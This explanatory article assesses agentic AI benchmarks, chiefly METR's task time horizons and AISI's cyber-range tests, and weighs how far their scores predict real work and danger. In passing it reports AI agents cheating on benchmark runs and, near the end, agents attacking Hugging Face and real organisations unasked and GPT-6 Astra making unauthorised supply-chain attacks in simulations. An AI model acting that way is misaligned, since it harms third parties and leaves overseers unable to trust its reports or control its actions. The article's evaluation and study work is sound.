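An agentic benchmark is a test in which an AI system uses tools over many steps to finish a task, such as repairing a program or breaking into a simulated computer network. A good score is much better evidence of useful ability than a win at chess or Go, because the same general-purpose model does every task and many of the tasks resemble paid work. But the scores make models look better than they are at ordinary jobs, which often have vague instructions and results that a computer can't grade.

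### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Pay experts to do each task as fast as they can, and average the times of those who succeed.
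2. Run the model six times on each task, with tools and a limit on time and text.
3. Check for runs in which the model cheated, and correct their scores.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and find where it crosses 50%.

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the experts have about five years' experience on average. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone, because models usually finish several times faster than people do.

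Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months.

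### From half the time to most of the time

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time, so for practical purposes the 80% horizon is more useful. A simple way to estimate it is to assume that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. The chance of finishing is then:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

Under this rule, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 8.7 hours. METR's own 80% estimates have been well below what the rule predicts. The table shows two earlier models, and its GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

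| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by the simple rule | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

If the newest models resemble either of these, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about two to five hours at 80%. That is still a substantial piece of work, but a reader who saw only the 27-hour figure would probably imagine something much longer.

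The simple rule fails because some tasks are much harder for a model than others that take people just as long. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of failing had depended only on a task's length, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly every task.

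METR's curve allows for this variation. In simplified form it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^b)

The number b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b was about 0.8, which gives it roughly a 25% chance of success on an eight-hour task, compared with 9% under the simple rule. GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than the rule predicts, but more reliable on long ones. This also means that rerunning a model often doesn't help, because it may fail in the same place every time.

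### How exact is 27 hours?

These figures are very uncertain. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Much of the difficulty comes from long tasks, which are expensive to time because experts must be paid to spend days on them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the set it used in early 2026, and had estimated the rest.

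Small choices in the analysis also matter more when a model succeeds at nearly everything. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November figures include longer tasks, which should help, but this makes them harder to compare with earlier figures.

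The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon is also twice what it should be, and the doubling time stays the same.

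An error that affects only the long tasks would not cancel out in this way. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used stronger experts for the harder tasks. If so, those experts would have finished the hard tasks sooner than the people who did the easier ones would have. The hard tasks would then look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating progress.

### Which faults of game tests have returned?

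METR's main tasks, like games, have results that a computer can check, which makes them the easiest kind of task for AI companies to train models on. A model's time horizon may therefore be much longer on these tasks than on work of similar difficulty that a person has to judge.

METR has tested models on tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored and found no use for, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so this weakness may not last.

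Agentic benchmarks also resemble games in having fixed rules. Each of METR's tasks is self-contained and has clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and a lot of unwritten background. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when an automatic check scored it.

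The harness can affect scores on these tests as much as it affects scores on *Slay the Spire* or ARC-AGI-3. METR tries different harnesses for each model on a small, separate set of tasks before running the main test. This is a sensible precaution, because a harness tuned to the test tasks would inflate scores.

AI companies can still train their models on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes an earlier version of the test for having only 14 tasks in one important range of task lengths. Most of the tasks that could have been used in that range were hacking puzzles or machine learning problems, which METR had described publicly. The objection is reasonable, but a score raised by training on such tasks is less misleading than it would be for a game. Companies want models that can write software, and a model that learns to do so for the test can also do it for a customer.

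A second important difference from the game milestones is that METR gives the same model every task. AlphaZero needed a new network for each board game, whereas a model with a long horizon has debugged programs, trained other models and broken into test systems without anyone rebuilding it. The tasks are all done on a computer and belong to a few related fields, so this is evidence of fairly broad technical ability, not of ability at everything. METR found similar exponential growth in horizons in other fields, but their lengths were very different, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

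### Do the tests measure one general ability?

Epoch AI has found that models' scores on some of its benchmarks predict much of the variation in their scores on the others, so it can reasonably combine the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chess results never allowed this kind of comparison, because Deep Blue could not attempt any other test.

The shared variation might reflect general capability, but most of the tests also have clear instructions and answers that somebody can mark, so the index might partly measure how well models do on that kind of problem. Comparing old models with new ones also raises the correlation, as it does with game scores. Models that score high on one test usually score high on others, but this doesn't show how much of their ability carries over to work unlike any of the tests.

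Individual benchmarks can also fail to measure what their names suggest. Epoch AI audited OSWorld, a test of how well models use a computer's screen and mouse, and found that models could do many of the tasks by typing commands or writing short programs instead. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a model can use a screen and mouse than it appears, though it may be good evidence that the model can complete the tasks.

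Even a faultless test may not measure ability in equal units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good vertical axis for a graph. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether every ten-point gain on a benchmark, or every doubling of the horizon, is the same increase in ability. Without such a unit, a claim that AI is improving exponentially is a claim about the chosen measure.

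*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) provides some direct evidence that equal steps on METR's scale are not equally hard. It reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

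Lewis's argument is a good reason to distrust statements such as "this model is twice as capable". It matters less for comparing models, since one that completes longer tasks than another is probably better at such tasks, whatever the scale. People can also still directly measure things they care about, such as how much time a model saves a programmer or whether it can do a particular job.

### What happens in real work?

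An experiment with software developers gave an early warning about benchmarks. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they estimated that it had made them about 20% faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports the 19% figure.

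This result was compatible with the time horizons reported at the time, because the experiments measured different things. The developers knew their own code and could do many tasks quickly, while METR's horizon compares models with people who are new to a project. The models' work also had to meet those developers' standards, not just pass an automatic check. The result is strong evidence that benchmark scores and people's impressions can both mislead about time saved, but poor evidence about current models, which are far better than those of early 2025.

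The experiment was difficult to repeat because, by February 2026, many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. METR concluded that this was biasing its new results. If developers leave out the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate the benefit.

A newer design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them all to make the same program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The improvement between models therefore helped people as well as raising scores. But the task had a result that a computer could measure, so the pilot provides little evidence about vaguer work, and it doesn't show how either group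 would have done without AI.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the programmers who maintain real projects rejected half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. They objected to poor code quality or to code that broke the project's conventions. Fixes with these faults may need only a little more work, so the result doesn't mean that half were useless.

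*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models more directly, on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model can therefore lead a broad index of benchmarks without being good enough to do those employees' jobs.

Hong's result comes from a single research organisation, and a pass mark doesn't show how close a model came. A model could do most of a task well, save its user several hours and still fall short of what an employee would hand in. Still, this is better evidence than any time horizon about whether models could replace those employees, because the test used their actual work.

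Figures from inside AI companies suggest a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons that others have estimated from the Epoch index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, an estimated horizon of five hours would correspond to about nine minutes of real work.

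The size of this ratio is uncertain. The longer horizons are extrapolations from an index, not METR's measurements, and OpenAI, Google and METR may define a single task or success differently. Staff might also give models mainly the tasks they find awkward.

Naam's evidence on growth is harder to dismiss, because a constant difference in definitions would not affect the growth rate. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months is short, but if the difference continues, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to how quickly AI takes over whole jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for sharing the graph as if it showed how quickly this will happen. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

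### Are forecasters better now?

Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been good, though they tended to be too low. In a survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, people's forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. Customers were evidently paying for something the forecasters had underestimated, which counts against the view that benchmark progress had no practical value. But revenue also depends on prices and marketing, so this doesn't prove that models were more useful than their scores suggested.

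Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes predicting in January 2026 that the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she had adjusted it upwards because progress seemed to be speeding up. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she gave up on the prediction, calling her software forecasts much too conservative.

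In November the longest horizon was 27 hours, close to her original median. Another six weeks at the same rate of growth would bring it to about 35 hours, still within her range. METR had changed its set of tasks, which makes the comparison less reliable, but her January forecast seems to have been better than she thought in March. The estimate that changed her mind had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide to justify a large revision by itself.

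Cotra had other reasons to think she had been too cautious. In August 2026 she judged that AI milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Forecasts based on cybersecurity trends also underestimated the speed of progress. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that models' time horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every eight months, and by the following February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

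Forecasting a slowdown has not worked well either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to about tenfold a year, so growth would have to slow in 2027 for the prediction to hold.

Forecasters today get feedback sooner than the researchers who answered the 2016 survey did. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts repeatedly, and a new METR result tested forecasts from its eighth round soon after the panel had made them. Quick feedback should improve forecasts of benchmarks, but it won't improve forecasts about jobs or dangers unless somebody also measures those.

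### Testing the feared act itself

Some safety tests have a model attempt the task people are worried about. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether models can break into them. A Go win could support a prediction about hacking only if its methods worked in a quite different field, someone built a system that used them there, and that system understood real computers. To predict hacking ability from a successful attack on a realistic simulated network, we need to assume only that real networks are similar.

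The first of these networks that a model successfully attacked was small and weakly defended. The attack, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose security design had been reviewed, with no deliberately planted way in. Without a planted route, the test is much less like a puzzle. In most hacking exercises, players know that someone has hidden a solution and may guess what the designer had in mind.

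GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both successful models worked without human help and did original security research, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (quoted in Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

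GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all twelve attempts, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its true success rate there were below 78%. Because every attempt was on the same network, the result shows how reliably the model can break into that network, but not what share of similar networks it could break into.

Results are less dramatic in tests on a wider range of targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

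| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (completed attempts) | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

FrontierCyber shows a large improvement between two models that could both already do some serious hacking. The Zero Energy row alone could make the older model look harmless and the newer one unstoppable. A long attack on one network tends to exaggerate improvements, because a model that gets stuck at any stage scores nothing, while a somewhat better model may get through every stage.

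### What the cyber test leaves open

Zero Energy had no active defenders. Staff and monitoring software at a real company could detect an intruder who set off too many alerts and cut off their access before they did any damage. AISI had noted the same limitation in its earlier ranges, which also had no penalty for setting off alerts. The test doesn't show whether a model that had never needed to hide would do badly against good defenders or would learn to avoid detection if someone told it to. But many real organisations have nobody watching at night, so the result applies to them fairly directly.

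A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which made the test easier. The extra access isn't unrealistic, since real attackers sometimes begin with a stolen password. Repeating the attempts with the error corrected would show how much the extra access helped.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the public version might refuse an ordinary customer's request to attack a company. The safeguards protect people only while the most capable models stay under their developers' control. In 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, then during 2027 people will be able to run similarly capable models without safeguards.

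Whether this amounts to a dangerous level of ability depends on the threshold used. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is close to the second condition, and AISI considers its result to support a "Critical" rating for both Astra models. FrontierCyber is closer to the first condition, and its results are mixed.

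AISI told the models to attack, so Zero Energy tested their ability to do so, not whether they would attack unasked. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. AISI later reported that agents in one of its own routine tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. It also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Assessing the risk of dangerous planning requires testing both what a model can do and what it does unasked, because a capable model that misbehaves is more dangerous than one that is only capable or only badly behaved.

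### Questions to ask about a result

A few questions help with any result of this kind, including the next one to make the news.

| Question | METR's 27-hour horizon | AISI's Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model do, and how often? | It finished software tasks of that length about half the time | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into one network 12 times out of 12 |
| Who or what judged success? | Mostly a computer, with people checking for cheating | AISI, by whether the model had taken over the network |
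| What was easier than in real life? | The instructions were clear and the tasks self-contained | Nobody was defending the network, and the model began with extra access |
| Could training have prepared the model for it? | Yes, since companies train models on similar tasks | Partly, but there was no planted solution to recognise |
| Which test would be more informative? | Ordinary jobs, with colleagues or customers judging the work | Several new networks with active defenders |

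A result is strong evidence for a claim only if it would be unlikely were the claim false. A model could have a 27-hour horizon and still be unable to replace a software engineer, because much of an engineer's job is outside METR's tasks. A model could also have broken into Zero Energy even if good defenders would stop it. Neither result is therefore strong evidence that a model can replace an engineer or get past good defenders. But a model that could not break into a hardened, undefended network would be very unlikely to succeed 12 times in a row, so AISI's evidence that the model can do this is about as good as a test can provide.
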